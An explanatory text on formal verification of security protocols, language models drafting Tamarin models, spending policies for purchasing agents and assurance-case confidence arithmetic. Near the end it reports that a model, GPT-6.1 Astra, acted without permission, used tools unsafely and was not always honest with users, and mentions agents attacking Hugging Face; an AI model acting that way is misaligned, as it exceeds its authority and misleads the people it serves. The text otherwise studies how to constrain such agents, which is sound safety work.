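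### Lowe's attack on the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol

In 1978 Needham and Schroeder also published a protocol based on public keys, in which A and B show each other that they are present by exchanging nonces. Without the steps that fetch the keys, it has three messages:

```
(1)  A → B:  {N_A, A}K_B
(2)  B → A:  {N_A, N_B}K_A
(3)  A → B:  {N_B}K_B
```

Only B can read `N_A` in message 1, so A takes message 2 as B's answer. B takes message 3 as A's answer for the same reason. Burrows and colleagues analysed the protocol in BAN logic and concluded that A and B would finish with secrets that each believes only the two of them share.

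In the mid-1990s Gavin Lowe published an attack and showed that FDR, a program that searches all the states of a small model, could find it. A opens an ordinary session with C, who is dishonest:

```
(1)   A → C:  {N_A, A}K_C
(1′)  C → B:  {N_A, A}K_B          (C poses as A)
(2′)  B → A:  {N_A, N_B}K_A        (C lets this through)
(3)   A → C:  {N_B}K_C
(3′)  C → B:  {N_B}K_B             (C poses as A)
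```

C cannot read message 2′, but A can, and A takes it for C's reply because it contains `N_A`. A decrypts `N_B` and sends it to C. By the end, B believes it has been talking to A, and C knows both nonces. Lowe fixed this by adding B's name to message 2, which becomes `{N_A, N_B, B}K_A`. A then stops because it sees B's name where it expects C's.

BAN logic missed this partly because it assumes that all principals are honest, including C, which has its own key. An honest C would have kept `N_A` to itself. Idealisation also contributed, because the idealised message 2 states that `N_B` is a secret between A and B, although the real message does not mention B. A trace model contains only the nonces, names and keys, so the analyst cannot add a missing name when interpreting the message.

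In *The Descent of BAN*, Paulson calls Lowe's attack a classic example of a dispute about working assumptions. The traditional threat model assumed that all criminals were outside the system, so A would never open a session with C. A prover given that assumption would find no attack. FDR found one because Lowe's model let A talk to a dishonest insider.

For a purchasing agent, it is reasonable to assume a dishonest insider, since an agent that deals with many merchants will eventually meet one that cheats. Alice's protocol has a similar weakness. Suppose Alice also lets G buy from a merchant C, which has recorded G's token for M from an earlier order.

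```
M → C:  N_M                              (C poses as G)
C → G:  N_M                              (C presents it as its own nonce)
G → C:  G's token for C,  {order, N_M}K_G⁻¹
C → M:  {T}K_S⁻¹,  {order, N_M}K_G⁻¹     (C poses as G)
```

The token names M, the signature on the order is G's, and the nonce is the one M has just issued, so M ships the goods and charges Alice for an order that G placed with somebody else. The BAN derivation in the earlier section still succeeds, because G did sign the order together with `N_M`. If G signs `{order, M, N_M}K_G⁻¹` instead, C cannot use the signature at M unless C gets G to sign an order naming M.

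Tamarin would find this attack when checking the lemma above, which requires an earlier `Ordered(G, M, order)`. If the analyst had left out the merchant and written `Ordered(G, order)`, Tamarin would have proved the lemma for the same flawed protocol, because G had placed that order with someone.

Paulson's other example concerns record-keeping. In a protocol by Zhou and Gollmann, a trusted third party helps Alice and Bob exchange evidence that each has agreed to a contract. Gürgens and Rudolph showed that Alice could reuse an old session identifier after the third party had erased its records, and so obtain evidence against Bob while he had none against her. A model that gives the third party unlimited storage would not contain this attack. In practice, the outcome depends on how long the third party keeps its archives and whether it consults them in a dispute. The same questions apply to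 M's record of used nonces and weekly totals, and an analyst can easily write a rule in which M keeps every record for ever.

### Proofs about every possible trace

FDR searches exhaustively, so it needs a small model, which Paulson notes requires drastic simplifications. His own method covers traces of any length. He writes each protocol step as a rule for adding an event to a trace, such as "if B has received a message of this form, B may send that one". B never knows who really sent a message, so the rule may not use the true sender's name. Honest parties may answer old messages, answer several times, or not answer. Further rules let the attacker send anything in `synth(analz H)` and let session keys leak by accident. The attacker also holds the keys of some compromised parties and can take part in the protocol as a normal member, as in Lowe's attack.

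The analyst then uses mathematical induction, showing that a property holds for the empty trace and that no rule can break it, so it holds for every trace the rules can produce. For example, to show that the attacker never learns an honest party's long-term private key, the analyst checks that no rule sends one. Secrecy of session keys takes much longer to prove, because the attacker may already hold some keys and might use them to get others. Paulson used the proof assistant Isabelle, which checks every step, and estimated that a protocol could take as little as a week or two of human effort.

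Failed proofs can reveal attacks here too. When a rule seems to break a property, simplifying that case may show the analyst the exact conditions under which the property fails. Paulson found a flaw this way in the simplified version of Otway–Rees that Burrows and colleagues had recommended. He did not know that Mao and Boyd had already found it.

Some arguments are harder to make in trace models than in BAN logic. Paulson found that reasoning about freshness in the Yahalom protocol was quite easy in BAN logic but took much more work in his inductive model.

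### A delegation protocol for AI agents

AITH (AI Trust Handshake) is a recent delegation protocol (Chen, 2026). The user signs one certificate at the start, so the agent does not need a new signature for each operation. A "boundary engine" runs six checks on every operation, which cover hard limits, rate limits and conditions for calling in a person. The user can revoke the certificate, and the protocol sends out notice of this within one second. Chen reports that Tamarin verified all five of the protocol's security theorems against a Dolev–Yao attacker.

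Chen offers the formal model on request. Without it, nobody can check whether its rules match the protocol or whether its lemmas express what a user would want. The proofs also provide no evidence that AITH's signatures will resist a quantum computer, because a symbolic model assumes that no attacker can forge a signature. The claim of quantum resistance depends on the signature standard, ML-DSA.

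The revocation claim has a more serious problem. A Dolev–Yao attacker can block any message, including a revocation, so no theorem about such an attacker can guarantee that M receives notice within a second that Alice has cancelled G's authority. M could refuse orders unless it has recently received confirmation that the certificate is still valid, but then an attacker could stop all of G's orders by blocking the confirmations. The one-second figure is still useful, but it must assume a network that delivers its messages.

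Chen also simulated 100,000 operations. The agent carried out 79.5% by itself, and the system referred 6.1% to a person and blocked 14.4%. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) cites these figures and describes the referrals as an example of a system that stops and reports when its authority is uncertain. This describes the design fairly, but the percentages depend on which operations Chen chose to simulate and do not show how many of the blocked operations were really unauthorised.

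### Getting language models to write the formal model

A model is faithful if the properties a prover proves about it are also true of the system it describes. A prover cannot check this, because its only input is the model. It can reject a model that has a syntax error or uses a value nobody has created, but people have to choose the message rules, the attacker's powers and the goals.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested nine language models on 700 tasks with reference files in the languages of seven provers. The best was a version of Claude 3.5. The provers could analyse only 15% of the complete formal models it wrote from English descriptions, and about 62% of those gave the expected verdict of safe or unsafe. Its overall score, which also covers easier tasks such as explaining a formal model or filling in missing lines, was 48.7 out of 100. All nine language models are old by the standards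 of late 2026, so the low share of usable files is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

How the benchmark judges correctness matters more, since a wrong model can easily yield the right one-word verdict. An illustration in *CrypFormBench* shows how small the difference between two models can be. It translates "the client sends a hash value" into a Tamarin rule with the `Out` fact in the middle, where Tamarin records events. The client sends the hash only if `Out` is among the results at the end. As printed, the rule sends nothing, so an attacker could never learn the hash from it.

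Xiao and colleagues divide the work in their system, MASTA, among three language-model agents. The Architect writes the rules and, after each new one, uses Tamarin to check whether an honest run of the protocol is still possible. The Auditor writes the lemmas. The Arbiter reads Tamarin's latest verdict and decides which of the other two should work next. Xiao and colleagues separated the jobs because an agent that checks its own work tends to miss its mistakes. When they removed the Arbiter in a test on five protocols, the scores for lemmas and verdicts fell to zero.

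The benchmark has ten protocols, along with 101 variants that change a protocol harmlessly and 38 that introduce a security flaw. MASTA, running on the model Qwen 3.5-plus, scored 0.829 out of 1 for reproducing the sequence of messages and 0.699 for writing the same lemmas as the experts. It scored 0.567 for matching the reference model's verdicts, slightly below Claude Code with Opus 4.7, which scored 0.594.

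MASTA's most impressive result is that its models exposed the flaw in all 38 faulty variants. But Xiao and colleagues count a flaw as exposed if Tamarin refutes at least one of the relevant lemmas. A lemma might also fail because of an unrelated mistake in the model, and the middling score for verdicts on the unmodified protocols makes that a real possibility. Another problem, which Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, is that the language models' training data may have included public Tamarin models of some of these protocols. A company's new delegation protocol would not have that advantage.

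### An intermediate form that people can check

*Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) puts a human reviewer between a protocol's description and its formal model. A language model first fills in a structured form that lists who creates each value, who holds which keys, what each message contains, what each party checks, what the attacker can do and which properties the prover should test. For each field, the model quotes the supporting passage of the description or marks the entry as an inference or an assumption. The reviewer corrects the form, and the system generates the Tamarin model from the corrected version. The system may repair syntax errors automatically, but it must consult the reviewer before it moves a check or weakens the attacker, because otherwise it could make a proof succeed by changing the protocol.

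A complete form may have hundreds of fields, so the system ranks them for review:

```
priority = max(1 − evidence, 1 − consistency) × impact
```

Evidence measures how directly the description supports the field, consistency measures how well it fits the other fields, and impact measures how much an error would change the result. Suppose a field for Alice's protocol reads "M compares the key in the token with the key on the order", with evidence 0.3, consistency 0.9 and impact 1. Its priority is 0.7, so the reviewer should look at it early. A mistake in a low-impact field can wait.

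The system's handling of KEMTLS, a variant of TLS, shows the value and the weakness of this ranking. The description said the server sends its certificate "in the same server-to-client flight" as its greeting. The language model put both into one unencrypted message, although the certificate should be sent separately and encrypted. The message's fields got high evidence scores because every item in them appeared in the text. Only the related checks, which had no support in the text and got top priority, led the reviewer to the mistake.

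Li, Cai and colleagues tried the system on 18 protocols. These are their results alongside those of the other two studies:

| Study and language model | Models the prover could process | Results that matched expectations |
|---|---|---|
| *CrypFormBench*, Claude 3.5 | 15% | 62% of the usable models gave the right verdict |
| Li, Cai and colleagues, GPT-4o | 1 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Li, Cai and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
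| Li, Cai and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 18 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Xiao and colleagues, Qwen 3.5-plus | No separate figure | Score of 0.567 for matching verdicts |

The tasks differ, so the rows cannot be used to rank the systems. They show that producing usable syntax is no longer the main obstacle for the stronger models. Otway–Rees was one of the four protocols for which GPT-5.5's model did not produce the expected results.

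Li, Cai and colleagues then compared GPT-5.5's models with ones written by experts. They measured agreement with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model adds or omits things. Agreement was highest on where values come from (0.714) and lowest on the checks that parties carry out (0.478). In GPT-5.5's model of the EDHOC protocol, a single process played both parties and verified a signature it had just made, with no message from the network in between. Such a model leaves an attacker little to do, so proving it secure is weak evidence that the protocol itself is secure.

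These differences remained even though reviewers had judged 99.96% of the fields that GPT-5.5 filled in to be acceptable. That percentage doesn't account for checks or attacker powers that GPT-5.5 left out, because a reviewer who goes through the fields one by one sees only what it wrote. Omissions are among the most dangerous errors in a security model. Reviewers would probably catch more of them if they listed the checks they expected before opening the form.

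The same system also modelled session hijacking in MCP, based on published descriptions of the attack. Tamarin verified two exists-trace lemmas, which showed that the attacks are possible in the model. It refuted a third lemma, which required the server to establish that a sender was authorised before accepting a request, because the modelled server needed only a matching session identifier.

### Starting from the code

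Analysts can also derive the formal model from the code that will run. If M's code never reads the "agent" field in the token, a model extracted from that code will not check the field, and a prover can find the attack by H that an analyst working from the design diagram would miss. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) explains why this matters for agents. A protocol's specification may omit a security control. Even when the specification includes it, two protocols may each leave it to the other, or the library that developers use may not enforce it. A model based only on the specifications could not expose a library that skips a required check. The paper's framework, AgentThread, links passages in the specifications of five agent protocols, including MCP, to tests.

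Extracting a model from code still involves translation. The extraction program has to simplify libraries, databases and cryptographic functions, and it may lose a detail that matters. Code also doesn't show everything its programmers intended. If M's programmers forgot the weekly limit, the extracted model will lack it too, and a prover won't detect the omission unless someone writes a lemma about the limit. Extraction therefore helps most with the message rules, and people still have to supply the goals and decide what the attacker can do.

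### From Alice's sentence to a policy

Permissions need a second translation, from the user's words to rules that a machine can apply. Suppose Alice writes, "G can buy office supplies from M, up to $2,000 a time and $5,000 a week." A language model might turn this into Cedar, a policy language that Amazon developed:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"G",
  action    == Action::"order",
  resource  == Merchant::"M"
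) when {
  context.amount <= 2000 &&
  context.spentThisWeek + context.amount <= 5000
};
```

Cedar can check such a policy against a schema, which lists the kinds of principals, actions and data that the system uses. This check would reject a misspelt field or an attempt to compare an amount with a name. It would accept the policy above, even though the restriction to office supplies is missing. It would also accept the policy if M records amounts in cents, in which case G could spend only $20 per order. The policy also doesn't determine whether `spentThisWeek` counts spending since Monday or over the last seven days, because M calculates that number elsewhere.

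So a program can check the policy's structure, but it can check the policy's meaning only against Alice's sentence, which may not be specific enough. For example, Alice may not have thought about whether delivery charges count towards the $2,000. A better language model would make fewer mistakes such as dropping "office supplies", but it would still have to ask Alice whether the limit includes delivery.

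The protocol results also give some reason for caution about the slips. Language models reproduced a protocol's checks less accurately than anything else Li, Cai and colleagues measured, and a permission consists almost entirely of checks. But a spending policy is much shorter than a security protocol, so error rates could well be lower. Measuring them properly would require testing whether policies allow the requests their users would allow, because two policies may look quite different and still allow the same requests.

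Alice can also check the policy without reading Cedar by judging concrete requests. The system could ask her, "G has spent $3,800 since Monday and wants to place an order for $1,500. Should M accept it?" Or it could ask about a $1,950 order for office chairs. If the system has two drafts of a policy, a logical solver can look for a request that one permits and the other refuses, and the system can ask her about that request. This won't find a mistake that both drafts share, but it makes good use of the few questions that a busy user will answer.

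### Testing a model before relying on it

Before trusting a proof, an analyst should confirm that the model allows an honest run. Suppose M's rule requires a fact called `TokenChecked`, but no other rule produces it. M can then never accept an order, and Tamarin will quickly prove that M never accepts a bad one. An exists-trace lemma stating that M can accept an order G placed would fail, exposing the mistake. Xiao and colleagues run a check of this kind after every new rule. They also give less credit for a proof with fewer steps than the expert's, because a short proof may mean that the protocol never ran. The analyst should also read the honest trace. In the EDHOC model, one process did the work of both parties, so a lemma stating only that the protocol can finish might succeed. The trace should show separate parties exchanging messages over the attacker-controlled network.

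The model should also reproduce a known attack when the analyst removes the protection against it. For Alice's protocol, the analyst can take M's name out of the signed order and run the prover again. If C's attack doesn't appear, the model probably restricts the attacker too much, for instance because its rules let G deal only with honest merchants. If a lemma fails, the analyst still has to read the counterexample, since the failure may be unrelated to the missing name. Li, Cai and colleagues made a similar comparison for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and releases software automatically, by modelling three policies for choosing which build to release. The weakest let an attacker substitute a build from another run. The second prevented this but still accepted builds from untrusted copies of the project. The strictest stopped both attacks, and the researchers confirmed with a separate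 lemma that it still allowed a legitimate release.

Finally, two people should translate the protocol independently and compare their models before either sees the other's proof. They can run each other's lemmas and look for an attack that appears in only one model. If both work from the design diagram that labels an arrow "token for G", both may put G's name into a token that does not contain it. It would be better for one to work from the specification and the other from tokens that S has issued. Comparing two drafts from the same language model is a weaker test, because they are likely to share misreadings.

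## How an assurance case connects a proof to the deployed agent

Suppose a formal model of Alice's protocol has passed the tests just described, and a prover has shown that M never accepts an order outside her limits. The proof covers only the model, so to rely on it, M's owners need reasons to believe that the server receiving the orders behaves like the model, that S's private key is still secret, and that no order can bypass the check. An assurance case sets out these reasons as a structured argument supported by evidence. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's requirement that a safety case be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and applies the same definition to security and other properties.

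### Claims, argument steps and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that is true or false, such as "M's server refuses every altered token". Evidence is a record of something people have observed or measured, such as a test log. An argument step connects a claim to the claims or evidence beneath it and gives the reason they are enough to support it. The steps form a tree, with one main claim at the top and evidence at the bottom.

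Safety engineers began to ask for explicit arguments of this kind in the 1970s. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, proposed a stricter version, partly to cope with autonomous systems that depend on machine learning. They want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite, since weak evidence may fit both. One measure they recommend compares how likely the evidence e would be if the claim c were true with how likely it would be if c were false:

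```
P(e | c) − P(e | not c)
-----------------------
P(e | c) + P(e | not c)
```

A result near zero means the evidence is almost worthless, and a negative result means it counts against the claim. As an example with invented probabilities, take the claim that M's formal model is faithful. A prover might verify the main lemma 90% of the time if the model is faithful and 80% of the time if it isn't, because a model that gives the attacker too little power is easy to prove secure. The measure is then 0.06. Now suppose the analysts remove M's name from the signed order, and the prover finds the attack by the dishonest merchant C. If the prover is 95% likely to find it with a faithful model and 40% likely with an unfaithful one, the measure is 0.41. So a rediscovered attack is much better evidence of faithfulness than a successful proof. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend calculating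 the figure. They think that asking the question and answering "low", "medium" or "high" brings most of the benefit.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, also distinguish measured claims from useful ones. "M's server refused all 500 altered tokens that testers sent" is a measured claim, which the log supports directly. The useful claim is "M's server refuses every altered token". To infer the useful claim from the measured one, the testers need a theory of why those 500 tokens represent all the rest.

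### Deductive steps and their side conditions

In many assurance cases, the subclaims strongly support the claim above them but do not guarantee it. Suppose the claim is that M refuses every bad request, and the subclaims are that M refuses forged tokens, expired tokens and replayed orders. The claim may be false even if all three subclaims are true, because there may be a fourth kind of bad request.

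Assurance 2.0 calls for deductive steps, in which true subclaims make the conclusion certain. The analyst can make this step deductive by adding a side condition, "these are the only kinds of bad request", which then needs its own evidence. The condition puts an existing doubt into the diagram, where a reviewer can challenge it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using a placeholder condition early in a project, when nobody has the evidence yet. It reads, in effect, "something missing here", so work can continue and everybody can see that the step is incomplete.

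They also restrict the argument to five kinds of step. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, concretion makes a vague claim precise, and calculation derives one value from others. Evidence incorporation links a record to a measured claim. Substitution replaces a claim about one description of the system with a claim about another. A formal proof enters the case through substitution, because it establishes a property of the model and the analyst wants to claim the same property for the server. This step is valid only if the model is faithful to the server.

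### Defeaters, and when to stop looking for them

A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt some part of the case. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, a program that judges whether each test result is correct. Its developers validated it against the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed. That validation therefore provides no evidence about the changed requirements, although the oracle may still be sound. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim itself is false. If M's records contain an accepted order that brought a week's total to $5,300, that order is a rebutting defeater for the claim that M enforces the weekly limit.

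Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, let a reviewer attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any part of the argument, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Their software then treats that part and every claim that depends on it, including the top claim, as unsupported until somebody deals with the doubt. Investigators may refute the defeater by showing that it is mistaken, or they may sustain it, in which case the developers have to change the argument and perhaps the system. If the flaw is real but trivial, they may accept it as a residual risk and record why. Refuted defeaters remain in the file as commentary, so that the next reviewer with the same worry can read the answer.

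Reviewers also need to know when they have looked hard enough for reasons to doubt a claim. Rushby uses the indefeasibility criterion, which he takes from the philosophy of knowledge. Belief in a claim is indefeasible if no new information would make the reviewers withdraw it or, more realistically, if they cannot imagine any that would. The criterion responds to a puzzle about beliefs that are true by luck. In Bertrand Russell's example, somebody correctly believes it is two o'clock after looking at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier.

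M's owners could make the same mistake. Suppose a software update has left M's weekly counter stuck at zero, but Alice's agents have spent only $3,000 a week since then. The owners see no breach in the sales records and correctly believe that M has kept within the weekly limit. But M has done so only because Alice's agents spent little, and it could exceed the limit in the first busy week. A reviewer who asked what would change the owners' conclusion would want to see M refuse an order that would take the week's spending over the limit.

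One objection to indefeasibility is that nobody can know they have thought of everything. Rushby replies that the criterion is valuable because it is demanding. He also expects it to reduce frivolous challenges, since a nearly finished case already contains answers to most of them. This reply works better for accidental failures than for deliberate ones, because indefeasibility depends on what reviewers can imagine, and attackers look for what the reviewers missed. Before Lowe published his attack on Needham and Schroeder's public-key protocol, a careful reviewer who shared the usual assumption that attackers were outsiders could honestly have found no defeater.

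### The case for the orders that M accepts

The top claim for Alice is: every order M accepts from G is one Alice authorised. "Authorised" needs a concretion step first. Here it means that the order is within the limits Alice confirmed to S and that M accepts it while the permission is in force. By this definition, $1,950 worth of unwanted office chairs counts as authorised. Four subclaims support the top claim:

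| Subclaim | Evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is correct | A small, separate program has checked every line | The checker has a bug that lets an invalid step through (undercutting) |
| The model is faithful | Two analysts translated the protocol independently and their models agree; the prover finds C's attack when they remove M's name | The model checks and updates the weekly total in one operation, but M's server does so in two (rebutting) |
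| The assumptions hold in deployment | An audit of how S stores its private key and confirms who has logged in | G writes its private key to a log that its sub-agents can read (rebutting) |
| Every order passes the enforcement point | A code review and M's network settings show only one route into the order database | A staff tool for telephone orders writes straight to the database (rebutting) |

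The enforcement point is the component of M's server that accepts or refuses an order at the moment the order would take effect. M accepts no unauthorised order if four conditions are met: the theorem follows from the model and the assumptions, everything proved of the model is true of the enforcement point whenever the assumptions hold, the assumptions do hold, and every order goes through the enforcement point.

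This reasoning needs one more side condition, that the theorem means the same as the top claim. The authentication proof for Alice's token would not meet it, because that proof covers the limit for each order but leaves the $5,000 weekly limit to M's running total. M's owners would have to prove a stronger theorem that includes the running total, or support the weekly limit with separate evidence about the counter. If they prove the stronger theorem, the defeater for faithfulness in the table becomes serious, because two simultaneous orders could break the weekly limit.

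The four subclaims rest on very different kinds of evidence. A program can check a proof line by line and will give the same answer every time. Faithfulness depends on people's reading of the protocol, with all its sources of translation error. Evidence about deployment goes out of date. The audit of S's key may have been accurate in March, but an intruder could have copied the key in April. A code review supports the claim about the enforcement point only for the version that the reviewers read, so a new staff tool can invalidate that claim even if the proof hasn't changed.

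### What the agent can still attempt

The top claim is about the orders M accepts. G may ask for $50,000 worth of laptops a hundred times a day, and the claim remains true as long as M refuses every time. The claim deliberately leaves out G's behaviour, because a language model's behaviour is much harder to argue about than that of a short program that compares amounts. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, warn that people who build a case for an existing AI system may find no reasons to put into it, because such systems lack the structure and design that could provide them. M's enforcement point applies an alternative they mention, which is to place the component, here G, in an architecture where it needs little or no trust.

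According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, GPT-6.1 Astra failed to ask permission in OpenAI's tests, at times used external tools even where that might be unsafe, and was not always honest with users about what it had done. If G ran on such a model, M would still refuse its excessive orders. But M's check would not stop G from ordering from a different merchant, or from telling Alice that it had bought paper when it had bought chairs.

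A claim that G never attempts an unauthorised order would need evidence about G itself, such as tests in which people try to provoke it into attempting one. Those tests would cover only a sample of situations, and M's owners would have to repeat them whenever G's developer changed the model. M's owners can do without this evidence, but Alice still has good reason to want it, since she would rather have an agent that respects her wishes than one whose orders M keeps refusing.

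### Illustrative numbers

Suppose an assessor assigns each subclaim a confidence, meaning the assessor's own estimate of the probability that it is true. The figures here are invented: 0.99 for the proof, 0.90 for the model, 0.95 for the assumptions and 0.95 for the enforcement point. If the four are independent, the confidence that all of them are true is:

```
0.99 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.80
```

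The assessor can also do without independence by adding up the doubts:

```
0.01 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.21
```

The probability that at least one subclaim is false is at most this sum, so confidence that all four are true is at least 0.79 and at most 0.90, the confidence in the weakest subclaim.

A perfect proof would raise the product only from 0.80 to 0.81, while raising confidence in the model's faithfulness from 0.90 to 0.99 would bring it to 0.88. With these figures, a second independent translation of the protocol would be a much better use of a month than a more rigorous proof. But if nobody had checked the proof and the assessor gave it 0.60, it would be better to improve the proof first.

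The subclaims may not be independent. If the same engineers wrote the model and the enforcement point, a misunderstanding about the weekly limit would probably affect both. The assessor might then judge the enforcement point 99% likely to catch every order if the model is faithful, even though its overall likelihood of doing so is still 95%. The product becomes 0.84. Shared misunderstandings make failures more likely to occur together, which raises the chance that nothing has failed if the individual confidences stay the same.

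### How Bloomfield and Rushby combine confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend either multiplying the confidences in subclaims or adding the doubts about them, but in 2025 they withdrew that recommendation for general use. With both methods, confidence falls at every level of the argument, so the top claim of a large case always looks doubtful. Both methods also ignore the reasons for having several subclaims. In the new method, the calculation depends on how the subclaims remove doubts about the claim above them.

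If two lines of evidence support the same claim and are likely to fail for different reasons, the assessor multiplies the doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a claim that some software contains no unreachable code, with 95% confidence from testing and 90% from automatic analysis of the code. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. The assessor then multiplies this by the confidence in the side condition, here that the two methods are independent and diverse. If that confidence is 90%, the result falls to 89.5%, which is less than the 95% assigned to testing alone.

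If each subclaim covers a separate part of the risk, such as a different hazard, the assessor averages the confidences, weighted by the size of each part. If every subclaim is necessary, the assessor multiplies the confidences, each conditional on the earlier subclaims being true. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this to an AI safety case that Stephen Barrett and colleagues had assessed. The case claimed that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer would have to detect a new kind of cyberattack, revise the safety case and then take the system offline. The confidences for these steps were 48%, 81% and 56%, which multiply to about 22%. Adding the doubts instead gives no guaranteed minimum confidence, because they total more than 100%.

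The method used to combine confidence in subclaims can affect the overall confidence more than the individual values do. For three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, Bloomfield and Rushby get an overall confidence of 0.55 by adding doubts, 0.61 by multiplying confidences, 0.85 by taking a plain average and 0.997 by multiplying doubts.

In Alice's case, all four subclaims are necessary, because a sound enforcement point doesn't make up for a stolen key. The product is therefore still the right calculation under the new method, and it gives the same 0.80. A plain average would give 0.95. The other calculations apply lower in the tree. If two analysts translate the protocol separately, and each translation alone would justify 0.80 confidence in the model, multiplying the doubts gives 0.04, which leaves 0.96 confidence. With 0.90 confidence that the analysts worked independently,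 the result is 0.86. If both read G's name off the same misleading diagram, the second translation adds no confidence.

Rushby also connects confidence in a case with the chance of trouble in operation. Let p be the probability that the system has no relevant fault, and q the probability that a faulty system fails on any one order. The probability of getting through n orders without a failure is:

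```
p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n
```

With p at 0.80 and q at one in a thousand, M has an 87% chance of handling 1,000 orders without accepting an unauthorised one. As n grows, that chance falls towards 80% but never below it. Rushby takes this model from Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo and applies it to aircraft, where p should be above 0.9 and a record of flights without failure supplies the rest of the confidence. The model treats the demands on the system as independent, which is reasonable for weather and worn parts. But an attacker who finds one request that M wrongly accepts will send it repeatedly, so M's owners should rely little on the second term.

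They can still use p to compare costs. Suppose unauthorised orders would cost $2,000 a month if the case is wrong and nothing if it is right. The expected loss is $400 a month at a confidence of 0.80 and $240 at 0.88, so better evidence of faithfulness is worth about $160 a month.

### Doubts about formal arguments and about numbers

In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon asks whether formalising an assurance argument helps. He accepts that engineers can sometimes prove that source code meets a formal specification, but it doesn't follow that writing an argument about a whole system in logic improves the argument, or that any improvement justifies the cost. Formalisation may even do harm by limiting the audience to people who can read formal logic. In Alice's case, the person who knows about the telephone-order tool probably works in M's sales department, and she couldn't object to a mistake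 about the tool if the argument were written in logic she can't read.

Assurance 2.0 largely avoids this problem. Its claims are written in careful but ordinary English, and the logic that connects them needs little more than "and" and "if". Software can check that the steps fit together, while people judge whether each step is credible. The saleswoman can read the claim "every order passes the enforcement point" and point out that her orders don't.

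Graydon's question about benefit is harder to answer. Bloomfield and Rushby support their stricter rules with practical experience and the philosophy of knowledge, but neither shows that reviewers find more mistakes with the rules than without them. Requiring deductive steps does expose the gap between a theorem about single orders and a claim that includes the weekly total, although an attentive reader of a prose argument might also have noticed it. Writing "the model is faithful" as a premise also does not establish that the model is faithful.

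Numbers have attracted sharper criticism. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve methods. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another, and most of the rest used theories of evidence that allow for ignorance as well as belief and disbelief. Graydon and Holloway took the worked examples of each method's inventors, altered them slightly, and found that every method could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several of these counterexamples:

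- A claim has twenty subclaims, of which nineteen have high confidence and one has very low confidence. Many methods still give the claim high confidence.
- Two subclaims have confidences of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If the analyst splits the stronger one into ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything new.
- A system is safe if its engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list and the list is complete. When confidence in the list drops from 85% to 0.01%, one method lowers confidence in safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

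Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would not reach these results, because they calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument sound, and reviewers would already have rejected a subclaim with very low confidence. In the hazard example, completeness of the list is a side condition, so its confidence multiplies the result. With the original figure of 85% for completeness, they get 76.5%, and at 0.01% they would reject the case. They call the example of splitting subclaims contrived, because ten small test campaigns would each justify less confidence than one large campaign.

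The reply works against the extreme examples, but it relies on people to judge whether each subclaim is true and how the subclaims are related, and no formula checks those judgements. If confidence in the faithfulness of M's model were only 0.30, a plain average of the confidence in the four subclaims would still be 0.80, which is what the correct calculation gave when confidence in faithfulness was 0.90. Bloomfield and Rushby would avoid this error, but a manager who saw only the final figure couldn't tell the two cases apart.

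Splitting a claim can distort the product too. If the assessor divides "the assumptions hold" into five assumptions and gives each 0.95 out of habit, confidence in the top claim falls from 0.80 to 0.65. To keep the original 0.95 for the group, each assumption would need about 0.99, and few people can tell 0.95 confidence from 0.99.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that practitioners have shown little enthusiasm for such figures. In studies by Simon Diemert and colleagues, participants doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number". Verbal and numerical estimates have both misled people. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and before the Challenger disaster, managers trusted numerical risk estimates over their engineers' worries about the seals. M's owners can most defensibly use the figures to find the weakest subclaim.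 The comparison between a better proof and a better model holds under moderate changes in the inputs, but the 0.80 does not.

### Where developers stood in 2026

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that companies building the most capable AI systems should be able to explain why they think those systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposed safety cases as one way to do so. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe the debate about such cases as "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

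OpenAI took up the idea after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI's "aspirational north star" is for this documentation to amount to a safety case, but it admits that it is hard to make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

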